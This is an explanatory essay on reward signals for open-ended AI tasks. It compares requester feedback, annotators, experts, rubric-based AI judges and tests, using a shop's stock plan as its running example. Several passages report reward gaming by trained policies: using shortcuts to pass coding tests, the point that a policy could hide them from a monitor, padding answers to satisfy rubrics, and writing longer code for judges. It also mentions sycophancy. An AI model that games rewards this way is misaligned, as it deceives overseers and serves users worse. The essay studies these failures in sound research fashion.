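# Is the requester's own feedback the best reward signal for tasks with no specifiable perfect action?

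## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by grading its actions with a number, called the reward signal, and shifting its behaviour toward actions that earn high numbers. The system, viewed as a rule for choosing actions, is called the policy. For some tasks, a program can produce the reward signal, for example by checking a formal proof line by line or running a complete set of tests on a piece of code.

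Many requests have no such check. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors sort the requests that customers sent to early versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 57% were open-ended generation and brainstorming, against about 18% for classification and question answering, where automatic grading works fairly well. A task is open-ended if nobody can state its perfect action in advance or check it against an answer key. Its reward signal still has to come from somewhere, and the obvious source is the requester, the person who asked for the task, who holds the intent and cares about the result. Researchers disagree about whether that makes the requester's own feedback the best reward signal. Some would rather have other people or machines judge the result, and others object to maximising anybody's rating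 at all.

The border between checkable and open-ended work is less clear than the proof example suggests. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A person can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to write a score for one as a function of the robot's sensors. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) go further in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, suggesting that a true reward function might not exist for output that people judge by taste. Code seems easier to check, but that depends on having a complete set of tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), the group behind Alibaba's Qwen language models, found coding tasks whose tests checked something unrelated to the written request, and others whose tests required a typographical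 error from the original code.

### A shop owner's stock plan

In February, the owner of a garden-furniture shop might ask an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, for a six-month stock plan covering what to order, how much, from whom and when. Nobody could write down the perfect plan, because the right quantities depend on the weather, rival shops and what customers turn out to like.

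She also knows things that aren't in any file the agent can read. The back room floods in spring, so cushions cannot go there before May. One supplier gives her credit only because he is an old friend. She plans to close for two weeks in July. She might mention some of this in her request, but she would probably think of the rest only when she saw a plan that got it wrong. According to the Qwen Team, people often cannot spell out what they expect until a counterexample shows what they left out.

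When the plan arrives, she can see that it fits her budget and that it leaves out the July closure. She is less likely to notice that it is based on two-week delivery from a factory that needs six weeks in summer, or that the demand forecast counts Easter twice. By September she knows that the parasols ran out in June and that forty benches are still in the yard. A rating she gives then is hindsight feedback, which is feedback given after the consequences of an action have become visible.

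Even in hindsight, she sees only how much she sold under this plan, not how much she would have sold under another. Her sales records don't show the customer who left after finding no parasol, and a cold summer can lead to poor sales even when the plan was good.

### How a judgement becomes a reward

The standard way to use human judgements in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to learn, which is too much for a person to score. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the reward model, on a small number of human judgements to predict the score a rater would give, and used its scores in place of the rater's. Their raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

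For language models, the procedure begins with a policy that already does the task passably. Ouyang and colleagues got theirs by training GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by contractors. The policy then produces several outputs for the same request, between four and nine in their case, and a person ranks them. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, and each pair shows which of two outputs the rater preferred for that request.

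Next comes the fitting of the reward model, with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score *r* and that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives stock plan A a score of 1.5 and stock plan B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 0.73, which means the model predicts that the rater will pick A about 73 times in 100. Training then compares this prediction with the rater's choice. If she picked A, the loss (the quantity that training tries to shrink) is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and the adjustment moves the two scores slightly further apart. If she picked B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the adjustment moves the scores closer together and is nearly three times as strong. After tens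 of thousands of these adjustments, the scores settle where they best reproduce the raters' choices.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both would change no prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points predicts who wins and the absolute number has no meaning. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the preferred output is only better than whatever the rater saw beside it. A rater may prefer one of two plans even though both ignore the July closure.

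The other feature is how the formula treats mistakes. In the plain formula, a rater almost never picks the worse output once the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 73% to about 71%, and no gap can raise it above 95%. The correction accounts for slips of attention, but not for a rater who makes the same mistake every time.

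The last step trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a request *x* and an output *y*, the policy maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the output, π_start is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how much drift costs. Say that training has made plan A four times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so with β at 0.2 the penalty is 0.28, and plan A's score of 1.5 counts as 1.22. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the score goes on rising after the thing it stood for has stopped improving. Developers can repeat the whole cycle, with fresh comparisons on the newer policy's outputs.

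Neither formula depends on who made the comparisons. The raters in these two founding papers were mostly contractors. Christiano and colleagues gave theirs a description of one or two sentences for each task. Ouyang and colleagues asked about 40 contractors to infer what each customer had meant, and acknowledged that a contractor's reading of a prompt could differ from the customer's intention. Their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of contractors whose choices were not in the training data with 69.6%. These figures are good evidence that the models had learned something the contractors shared, but they provide little evidence about the customers, whose own judgments were not included.

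### Who could judge, and in what form

For the stock plan there are at least five possible judges:

- The requester, here the shop owner.
- An annotator, a person paid to rate outputs for requests that someone else made. The annotator reads the request and the plan and has never seen the shop.
- An expert, such as a retail buyer with twenty years in the trade. The forum post *benchmarking real work* gives a software equivalent: ask the maintainers of a project whether they would accept a piece of AI-written code.
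- An AI judge, which is a language model that rates another model's outputs.
- An automated test, for instance a program that adds up the orders and compares the total with the budget.

Much of the recent work on open-ended tasks relies on AI judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) formalizes the usual setup, in which the judge receives a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the particular request. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose the rubric for the stock plan gives weight 3 to staying within budget, 2 to covering the summer peak and 1 to stating assumptions. A plan that stays within budget and states its assumptions but doesn't cover the summer peak earns 4/6, or 0.67. A criterion that describes a fault can have a negative weight, which lowers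 the reward if the plan has that fault.

The reward then depends on the rubric. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write the criteria while playing several roles, among them a domain expert, an educator and the user. The simulated user stands in for the requester, but the model would have to guess about the flooding back room.

Judges can also give feedback in different forms. A rating scores one output, say 4 out of 5, while a comparison picks the better of two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that comparisons are generally easier to give and less prone to inconsistency, since a person who rates a single output has to supply her own idea of what a 3 looks like. But each comparison carries little information. A written correction ("move the cushions to May, the back room floods") carries far more and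 identifies the fault. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that written critiques are harder to collect and that developers do not often use them extensively.

Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from behaviour. The Qwen Team give two examples from conversations with coding assistants. A user who takes the result and moves straight on to a new requirement has probably approved of it, and one who rephrases the same requirement has probably rejected it. Such signals require no effort from the requester, but someone has to interpret them. For example, an owner who never reopens the stock plan may be content with it or may have thrown it away.

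The form of the feedback depends partly on who gives it. A paid annotator will rank nine plans because ranking is the job. The shop owner asked for one plan and normally sees only one, so she can provide the comparisons that the Bradley–Terry formula requires only if the product shows her two versions side by side, as some products do. Otherwise she gives a thumbs-up, a complaint or no response, and developers need other training methods to use that feedback.

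### What "best available" means

Whether the requester's feedback is the best available signal depends on how it compares with the alternatives on the same task. It could be the best even if requesters make many mistakes, and another signal could be better even if requesters are nearly always right. The answer may differ between stock plans, poems and medical advice.

The Qwen Team propose three criteria for the comparison. Scalability is whether developers can produce the signal cheaply in the quantities that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's true intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the signal stays faithful across varied and hostile inputs, and in particular while a policy that grows steadily stronger is training against it. Most existing signals, in their assessment, meet two of the three:

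| Signal | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | yes | no, they cover a thin layer of intent | relatively |
| AI judges | yes | yes | no, a stronger policy learns to exploit them |
| Expert review | no | yes | yes |

The stock plan example supports this fairly well. The budget check is easy to run and hard to fool, but it would pass a plan that spends the entire budget on benches. An AI judge can grade thousands of plans against a sensible rubric, until the policy learns that a confident paragraph headed "Assumptions" earns the point whatever it contains. The experienced buyer would catch that but will not read thousands of plans. The Qwen Team rank user feedback as the most faithful signal because it comes directly from the person who holds the intent.

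The table records the Qwen Team's judgement, and its entries are matters of degree. The team's own experiments show that "relatively robust" covers a wide range. On three coding benchmarks, a policy trained on test results alone passed the tests while using a suspected shortcut, such as looking up the published fix, in an average of 28.57% of its attempts. The figure fell to 0.56% when training also used a monitor to penalise those shortcuts, so tests with a monitor are a quite different signal from tests alone. "User feedback" is a similarly broad term, which could mean anything from a thumbs-up on delivery to a considered verdict later.

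### Informant, rater, target

The proposal that requesters should supply the reward combines three separate claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

One claim is that the requester is the best source of information about the task. In the stock-plan case this is true of some facts, because the owner knows about the back room and no annotator does. But she doesn't have to convey them through a rating. She could write a longer brief, or the agent could ask her ten questions before it starts, and the retail buyer could then use that information to judge the plan.

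A separate claim is that the requester is the best rater, the person whose verdict on a finished plan comes closest to how good the plan is for the shop. Knowledge of the shop helps a rater judge accurately, and so do patience and skill in reading plans. An owner who immediately checks for the July closure may still overlook the delivery times.

RLHF requires a still stronger claim, that the requester's rating is the best training target. That is, a policy trained hard to maximise her predicted ratings will write better plans than one trained on any other signal. Accuracy on ordinary plans does not guarantee this. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that developers fit a reward model to predict choices but then use it as an objective to maximise, and that this mismatch can produce a worse policy. A less accurate rater could even be a better target if her errors are random, because random errors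 tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, whereas a policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias toward confident prose. A good rater's judgments also need not serve as a target. According to Lambert, some applications train on the preferences they collect from users, while others use them only to compare models.

Practitioners have not settled whether the requester and the rater should be the same person. Lambert lists this as an open question and traces it to John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. The reason to separate the roles is sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with people or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. But separating them is awkward in practice, because a conversation of several turns cannot continue in real time if the person who wrote the question has to wait for someone else to pick the answer.

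## The argument for letting the requester judge

The argument that the requester should supply the reward has five premises:

1. Nobody can write down the perfect action for an open-ended task, so the reward signal has to be an evaluation of what the policy produced.
2. Judging a result is easier than specifying it in advance.
3. The requester holds the intent behind the task, and much of it is unspoken.
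4. The requester has a stake in the outcome and lives with it afterwards.
5. Every other judge works from a guess at that intent.

The conclusion is that the requester's own evaluation is the best reward signal available.

Premises 1 and 2 apply to any judge. An annotator who has never seen the garden-furniture shop also finds it easier to judge a stock plan than to write a formula for a good one. Premises 3 and 4 give the requester's advantages, and premise 5 uses them to compare the requester with other judges. The argument depends most on premise 5, because "best" is a comparative claim. An experienced retail buyer who could guess the owner's intent almost perfectly might be the better judge even if the first four premises were all true.

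### The backflip

The premises come from work published over nine years, and the early papers mostly addressed a different problem, which was how to train a system when nobody can write its reward. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Their best-known example is a simulated robot's backflip. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 of these choices, made in under an hour.

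OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post that accompanied the paper, describes the alternative, a reward function that members of the team spent two hours writing by hand. The function multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that rose with the robot's height, and added small terms for other movements. The robot learned to flip, but the team found the result much less elegant than the flip trained on human choices. The post calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify", which summarizes premise 2. The comparison is a demonstration rather than a measurement, because it covers one task and one attempt at a formula, and members of the same team decided which flip looked better.

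Contractors rated most of the paper's tasks, but the authors judged the backflips themselves. They were also the people who wanted a backflip, so in this early success of RLHF, the requesters rated their own task. They also judged Enduro, a racing game in which they wanted the car to stay level with the other cars. The game's score rewards overtaking, so a judge who assumed the usual goal would have trained the car to overtake.

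Still, the authors could have told a contractor in one sentence what they wanted from the car. In another task, they asked their raters to prefer clips in which a simulated walking robot stood upright, and this feedback trained the robot significantly better than synthetic comparisons computed from the task's true score. A requester's intent gives her an advantage as a judge only if she can't easily explain it to someone else.

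### Alignment as acting on the user's intentions

A year later, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) defined the alignment problem as how to create agents that behave as the user intends. They argued that designing a reward is hard partly because the user has only an implicit understanding of what she wants, which is an early version of premise 3. They proposed the same two steps as RLHF, with the user as the rater, and pointed out that this separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

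The approach assumes that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If the second assumption holds, the shop owner only has to judge how the plan turned out. She doesn't need to know which of forty orders caused a shortage or how to write a better plan, and the training algorithm identifies which choices led to the outcome.

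Leike and colleagues support the second assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick, since it only means following the route and ticking off the points. The analogy fits the budget in the stock plan, which anyone can add up, better than it fits the demand forecast, because nobody has an equivalent list to check the forecast against.

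They also named exceptions. A yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as to produce, although asking for an explanation usually makes checking easier. Some outcomes are too technical or complex for a user to judge unaided, and others, such as the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, appear too late for the user to judge them in time. They proposed keeping the user as the judge and giving her AI assistants. If an AI system wrote a fantasy novel, other systems could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so that the user could rate the book without reading every page. Each assistant has a narrower task than the system writing the novel, and users train it by the same method. It was an open question whether the assistants' mistakes would add up.

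This claim is about a requester with help, so it is easier to defend than the claim that her unaided thumbs-up is the best signal. The paper also doesn't make the comparison in premise 5. It considers one agent and one user, and sets aside whose preferences should count. It defines success as meeting the user's intentions, so any other judge can only estimate what those intentions are. But although the owner knows she wants parasols in stock in June, she isn't necessarily the best judge of whether a plan will get them there.

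### The Qwen Team's case for the user

The Qwen Team make the most direct case for the requester in *The Verification Horizon*. They argue that training against automated tests gives the policy practice on work that differs systematically from what people ask of it, because researchers rewrite tasks to suit the test, discard tasks that are hard to grade automatically, or score only some aspects of the result. For the open-ended tasks that this process leaves out, they propose the user as "the most ideal verifier", because the user started the task and "naturally cares" whether the agent completed it.

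The argument relies on premises 3 and 4. The team ranks user feedback as the most faithful signal because of premise 3. They also consider it relatively robust because of premise 4, since users judge the work by whether it was useful to them.

Proponents cite *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) to support the claim that requesters are hard to fool. *KTO* introduces a training method that needs only a verdict of desirable or undesirable on a single output, so it suits a requester who sees one plan and gives it a thumbs-up. It provides much less support for the claim about fooling users. The method borrows from prospect theory, which describes how people's choices regularly depart from expected value. For example, a person may accept a certain $60 over a gamble worth $80 on average, and a typical person weighs losses about 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. *KTO* shows that a training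 method can benefit from taking such biases into account, but it doesn't test whether a user's verdict on her own task is harder to game than an expert's. The claim therefore rests mainly on the idea that people notice when something they need doesn't work, which is plausible for a program that crashes and less so for a forecast.

The Qwen Team also reject the usual next step of fitting a reward model to users' feedback, preferring to train on the feedback itself. They argue that users' real intent is too varied and too often unstated for a fixed model to capture, and that a stronger policy would learn to exploit whatever the model missed. Because users rarely give scores, an AI judge labels each reply as approval, rejection or neither. The judge also gives its own opinion of whether the user's verdict was fair. For example, if the assistant followed its instructions but the user rejected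 the work, the judge can label the verdict "negative" and "unreasonable".

The users were senior software engineers at the company who worked with a coding assistant every day. The team reports that training on their feedback improved performance on five coding benchmarks. But these users both knew what they wanted and were experts in the work, so we can't tell from this result which of the two made their feedback valuable. A shop owner who has never written a demand forecast knows what they want from one but lacks the expertise.

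The team's doubts about premise 2 go further than those in the 2018 paper. They argue that coding agents are reversing the classical view that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A capable model can now easily produce an elaborate program, and it has become harder to establish that the program does what its user wanted than to write it.

The reversal weakens the argument without defeating it, because "easier than producing" can mean different things. The Qwen Team compare how hard it is to check a candidate reliably with how hard it is for a machine to produce one. Premise 2 compares how hard it is for the same person to judge a plan and to specify one. The owner may still find it far easier to spot that a plan ignores the July closure than to list every such requirement in advance. But it no longer follows that her judgement will be good enough. If an agent can write a forty-page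 plan in a minute and she needs a day to check it properly, she will probably check it badly.

The team also treat the user's feedback as only a partial solution. They argue for letting the requester judge open-ended work done in conversation, but they use tests for code repair, simulated browsing for web pages and an AI evaluator for very long projects. They conclude that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves.

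### What each premise needs

Premise 1 holds only for tasks whose important parts can't be specified. Most open-ended tasks also have parts that can be. In the stock plan, for example, a program can check the budget, so the owner's opinion adds nothing there. The argument applies only to the parts that can't be specified.

Premise 2 holds only if the requester can see the result. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this condition with small language models and simulated users. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day. A separate model, the reader, interpreted the user's reactions, and each night the models were trained on the attempts that seemed to have earned approval. On a simulated shopping site, where the user knew how each purchase had turned out, four of five models trained with the best version of the reader performed nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes.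 They kept this up for two weeks, then gradually fell behind.

In a second setting, the simulated customer could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had done the job. The reader interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Kongsilp's explanation is that a reaction carries no information the user did not have. The exact percentages may not hold for real people or larger models, but the principle doesn't depend on who the users are or how large the model is. An owner who hasn't noticed a delivery delay in February can't inform the policy about it by giving a thumbs-up.

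Premise 3 requires that some of the requester's intent be hard to put into words, not just missing from the request. The owner didn't mention the July closure because she didn't think of it, and the agent would have learned of it by asking one question. Her sense of which benches suit the shop is harder to convey, so her own reaction is more useful there. The premise also requires her intent to stay reasonably stable. If she wants something different by the time the plan arrives, her rating is a poor guide to how well the agent did what she asked, although it may be a good guide to what the agent should do next.

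Premise 4 holds only if caring leads the requester to check carefully and the consequences arrive before she gives her rating. The owner has more to lose from a bad plan than an annotator does, which gives her a reason to read it closely but not the time or skill to judge it. Most of the losses would also become visible only in summer, so hindsight feedback meets the timing condition better than a rating on delivery.

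Premise 5 is almost always true, but the argument also needs the guess to be a bad one. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which describes how to build AI judges for agents that operate a computer, gives an example of this kind of guessing. Its judge counts a task as successful if "a reasonable user" would consider it done. Users may disagree about that, so the designers assume that the main intent is what counts. If somebody asks an agent to book a table, the judge accepts any booking platform unless the request names one. Most diners will be happy with that, but not one who has a voucher for a particular site.

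Premise 5 is also in tension with the 2018 programme. Leike and colleagues based their first assumption on the intuition that most people can learn what others intend. If that is right, a conscientious annotator can often learn what the requester intends, and an AI judge that has read thousands of similar requests might too. The more easily a reward model can learn a user's intentions, the weaker the case that only the user can judge. Anyone defending the requester as the best judge has to hold that her intent is regular enough for a system to learn from her ratings, yet personal enough that other judges would get it wrong.

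### A model with two raters

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how bad the guess must be before the requester is the better judge. It covers only who rates more accurately before any policy has trained against the ratings.

Suppose an output's true value to the requester is the sum of its general quality, which any competent person in the field would recognise, and its fit, which is how well it suits this particular requester. The two are independent. Across outputs, quality has variance 1 and fit has variance *m*, so when *m* is 1, outputs vary as much in fit as in quality.

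The requester perceives both parts, but her rating includes random error with variance 2. An expert perceives quality alone, with a much smaller error of variance 0.25. The correlation between each rating and the true value is then

$$\text{requester: } \sqrt{\frac{1+m}{3+m}} \qquad\qquad \text{expert: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25\,(1+m)}}$$

A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings track true value perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are useless. When *m* is 1, true value has variance 2 and the requester's ratings have variance 4, so half of the variation in her ratings is error. Her correlation is the square root of one half, or 0.71. The expert makes far fewer mistakes but misses half of what matters, so the expert's correlation is 0.63.

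| Variance of fit (*m*) | Fit's share of true value's variance | Requester | Expert | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 | expert |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.65 | 0.73 | expert |
| 0.73 | 42% | 0.68 | 0.68 | about equal |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.63 | requester |
| 2 | 67% | 0.77 | 0.52 | requester |

The raters are equally skilled in every row, and only the task changes. The claim that the requester is the best judge therefore needs to specify the kind of task. A wedding speech probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because much of its value depends on what the couple and their guests will enjoy. A summary of a drug trial belongs near the top. The stock plan falls between them, since any good buyer can judge its delivery times but only the owner knows about the back room. These placements are guesses, because the model has no way to measure *m* for a real task.

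The crossing point also depends on the size of the errors. If better information or more time halved the variance of the requester's error, from 2 to 1, she would overtake the expert at an *m* of about 0.38. The assistants in the 2018 proposal are meant to provide this kind of improvement. Even an expert who judged quality with no error would only match the original requester, whose error variance is 2, at an *m* of 1, because the expert would still lack information that she has.

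The expert can be given some of that information, though. In this model, when *m* is 1, the requester leads by 0.71 to 0.63, but the two are level if her written brief lets the expert see about a fifth of the variation in fit. If the brief conveys half, the expert leads by 0.80 to 0.71. The requester's advantage therefore comes from the part of her intent that she cannot or does not write down, and a system that asks good questions before it starts work would shrink that advantage.

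The less accurate rating is still useful. When *m* is 0.25 and the expert is clearly better, the best weighted average of the two ratings reaches 0.84, against 0.80 for the expert alone. When *m* is 1, it reaches 0.79, against 0.71 for the requester alone. Combining the ratings helps because the requester perceives fit and the expert judges quality more consistently.

### Private standards or noise

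To apply the model to real tasks, researchers would have to separate fit from error, and disagreement between people doesn't do that. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) was based on the premise that people bring their own perspectives to seemingly identical labelling tasks. Participants wrote prompts for a language model that labelled tweets, and at the end they labelled 50 tweets by hand. They agreed very little, with an average kappa of 0.249, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

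That could mean that each participant applied a private standard, in which case only that participant could say whether the model had labelled a tweet correctly. It could also mean they labelled carelessly or found the categories confusing. The two-rater model has the same ambiguity. Suppose two requesters rate the same outputs, each by how well the output suits her. Their ratings correlate at 0.25 if *m* is 3 and they make no errors, but also if *m* is 0 and their errors have variance 3. In the first case, each requester judges her own task perfectly and the expert scores 0.45. In the second, the requester scores 0.50 and the expert 0.89.

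Asking people to rate the same outputs again some weeks later would help tell these cases apart. People who apply a private standard should repeat their earlier ratings, while people who rate at random should contradict themselves. But the test detects only errors that vary between ratings. An owner who always overlooks delivery times would look the same as one who doesn't mind late deliveries.

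## The argument for letting someone else judge

Someone can agree that the shop owner knows best what she wants and still think another judge should rate her stock plan. Much of the plan's quality depends on facts she may not know, however much she cares about the result, such as how long a factory takes to deliver in summer. If another judge catches more of the mistakes that would cost her money, a policy trained on that judge's ratings may serve her better, by her own standards, than one trained on her ratings.

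### Annotators with guidelines

The owner reads one plan, probably in a hurry. An annotator can compare nine plans for the same request, apply the same checklist to each, and so might notice that one plan's demand forecast is unusually optimistic. Developers can also give several annotators the same plan and drop the annotators whose ratings look careless. They can't check the owner's rating this way, because nobody else runs her shop.

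But an annotator won't know about the flooding back room unless it is in the request. An annotator without experience of the trade would probably also accept the two-week delivery time as readily as the owner does.

How much annotators notice depends on whom developers hire. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, sorted texts into categories that researchers had defined. The crowd workers agreed less with the human coders than language models did, even though the study screened out bots and blocked copying and pasting. A developer who can only afford an untrained crowd might do better with an AI judge.

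Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowd workers with screened experts on a dataset in which two of each had judged the same pairs of AI outputs. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups still gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But the experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs in the full dataset, so some of the gap between the groups may be chance. Two raters from each group are too few to tell how much.

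Using the experts' judgments instead of the crowd's did not change the ranking of the six AI models in the dataset, because most of the differences cancelled out. Jha expects the choice of raters to matter more in training, where a reward model learns from individual comparisons, but did not test this. Three AI judges in the same study agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Replacing annotators with an AI judge may therefore not bring a developer closer to expert opinion.

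### Experts

A retail buyer who has waited for garden furniture in July would question the two-week delivery time at once. The buyer would probably also notice that the forecast counts Easter twice, because the spring figures would look wrong. But the buyer could not tell from this experience that one supplier gives the owner credit out of friendship.

Some of the best recent evidence on what expert review adds comes from software. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these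 ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem. The AI agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't write acceptable patches.

The maintainers' verdicts were noisy too. METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. The estimate of one half allows for this noise, but a policy trained on such verdicts would still get noisy rewards.

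Maintainers also have to look after the code afterwards, so they resemble the shop owner as much as the retail buyer. The study doesn't show how much of the value of their judgment comes from their skill and how much from their stake in the project. It does show that a solution can satisfy the written request and still cause trouble for the people who maintain the project.

### Expert knowledge in a rubric

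An expert has time for only a few plans, so developers have tried asking experts to write the rubrics that AI judges apply.

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) used expert-written rubrics as the reward for tasks much like the stock plan. Of their 1,000 training requests, 39% were for business writing and 22% for scheduling. Each request had 10 to 40 criteria. Before writing the criteria, the experts read several AI responses and restated what the user wanted and why. In the paper's example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric that took the request literally would reward beginners' vocabulary lists. The experts also tested the AI judge on each criterion by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changed, then checking that the judge's verdict changed too.

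After training, a small model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on requests it had not seen. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside benchmarks, both of which also grade with rubrics. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which supplies training data, so they have a commercial interest in expert rubrics. The results are good evidence that the model learned to meet detailed criteria, but weaker evidence that the people making such requests would prefer its work.

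Human judges did compare the results in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). The task was to write research plans, which, like stock plans, are hard to grade because they take too long to carry out. A language model read finished papers and extracted from each a research goal and a rubric of ten things a sound plan for that goal should contain. A frozen copy of the starting model then graded each new plan against the rubric. In a study that took 225 hours, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and they approved 84% of the rubric items.

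These rubrics drew on projects other people had already finished, so the judge had a form of hindsight that the requester lacks at the start. A rubric for garden shops could similarly draw on hundreds of past seasons, and might check that parasols arrive before the first warm weekend. It would still omit the July closure unless the owner mentioned it. The experts also judged the research plans only on paper, and a plan that looks sound on paper can still fail.

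Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical questions, using machine-written rubrics and a strong AI judge, and then asked three leading AI models to compare its answers with those it gave before training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

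This is probably because 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% went to checks for errors or unwanted content. A rubric author can list what a plan should discuss far more easily than every way it could go wrong. In the stock plan example, a plan would earn the point for "discusses delivery times" even if it got them wrong.

Rubrics written by experts have less of this imbalance, but they still have some. In HealthBench, a test for which physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 health conversations, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1% of the weight still rewarded inclusion. Their judges without rubrics were AI models, which have their own biases, so the experiment shows that the two ways of judging conflict, but not which answers patients or doctors would prefer. The study of research plans may have avoided part of the problem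 by strictly limiting length, after early versions of the training produced much longer plans.

The AI judge can also misapply a good rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high scores on a criterion when the answer contains none of the required information. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weaker training judge made this sort of mistake more often as training went on. A panel of three stronger judges checked the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit, and the share they unanimously rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With the stronger training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

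Expert rubrics are also expensive. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write its medical and scientific rubrics from reference answers because human-written ones were scarce. But *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports a persistent gap between expert and machine-written rubrics on a benchmark built to compare them.

### Tests, and judges that use the product

A program can recompute every order in the stock plan and compare each delivery date with the supplier's published times, which the owner is unlikely to do. But tests miss anything nobody wrote a check for, as the maintainers' rejections show. They can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests taken from real software projects often check for one particular change, so they may reject other valid solutions. Similarly, a test modelled on last year's successful plan might reject any plan that didn't order forty benches.

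Policies can also pass tests by cheating. In *The Verification Horizon*, a monitor almost eliminated suspected shortcuts. It read the full record of each attempt, including commands, web access and edits, and reduced the reward when it found a suspicious pattern. An AI reviewer periodically searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The share of clean passes, which used no suspected shortcut, rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

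The total pass rate, counting both clean and suspect passes, was 68.79% without the monitor and 61.09% with it, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model that cheated more. The improvement is hard to measure independently, though, because the monitor used in training also decided which passes counted as clean. A policy that had learned to hide its shortcuts from the monitor would also have scored well.

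For web pages, the Qwen Team built a judge that uses the finished page. A model plans actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a real browser carries them out. A judge model then scores the recording and the code against a checklist. This setup can catch a form that fails when someone submits it, which a user who only glanced at the page would miss. Judges that saw only code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the policy learned to write more of it. Code length stayed stable with the judge that used the page. When the team used this judge to select training examples, the model's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

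A stock plan has no interface to test, so the nearest equivalent would be a simulation that ran the plan through a thousand invented summers and counted how often the parasols sold out. If the simulation included realistic delivery times, it could reveal the six-week delay in February, months before the owner would discover it. But its assessment of the number of parasols would depend on the customer demand its programmer had assumed.

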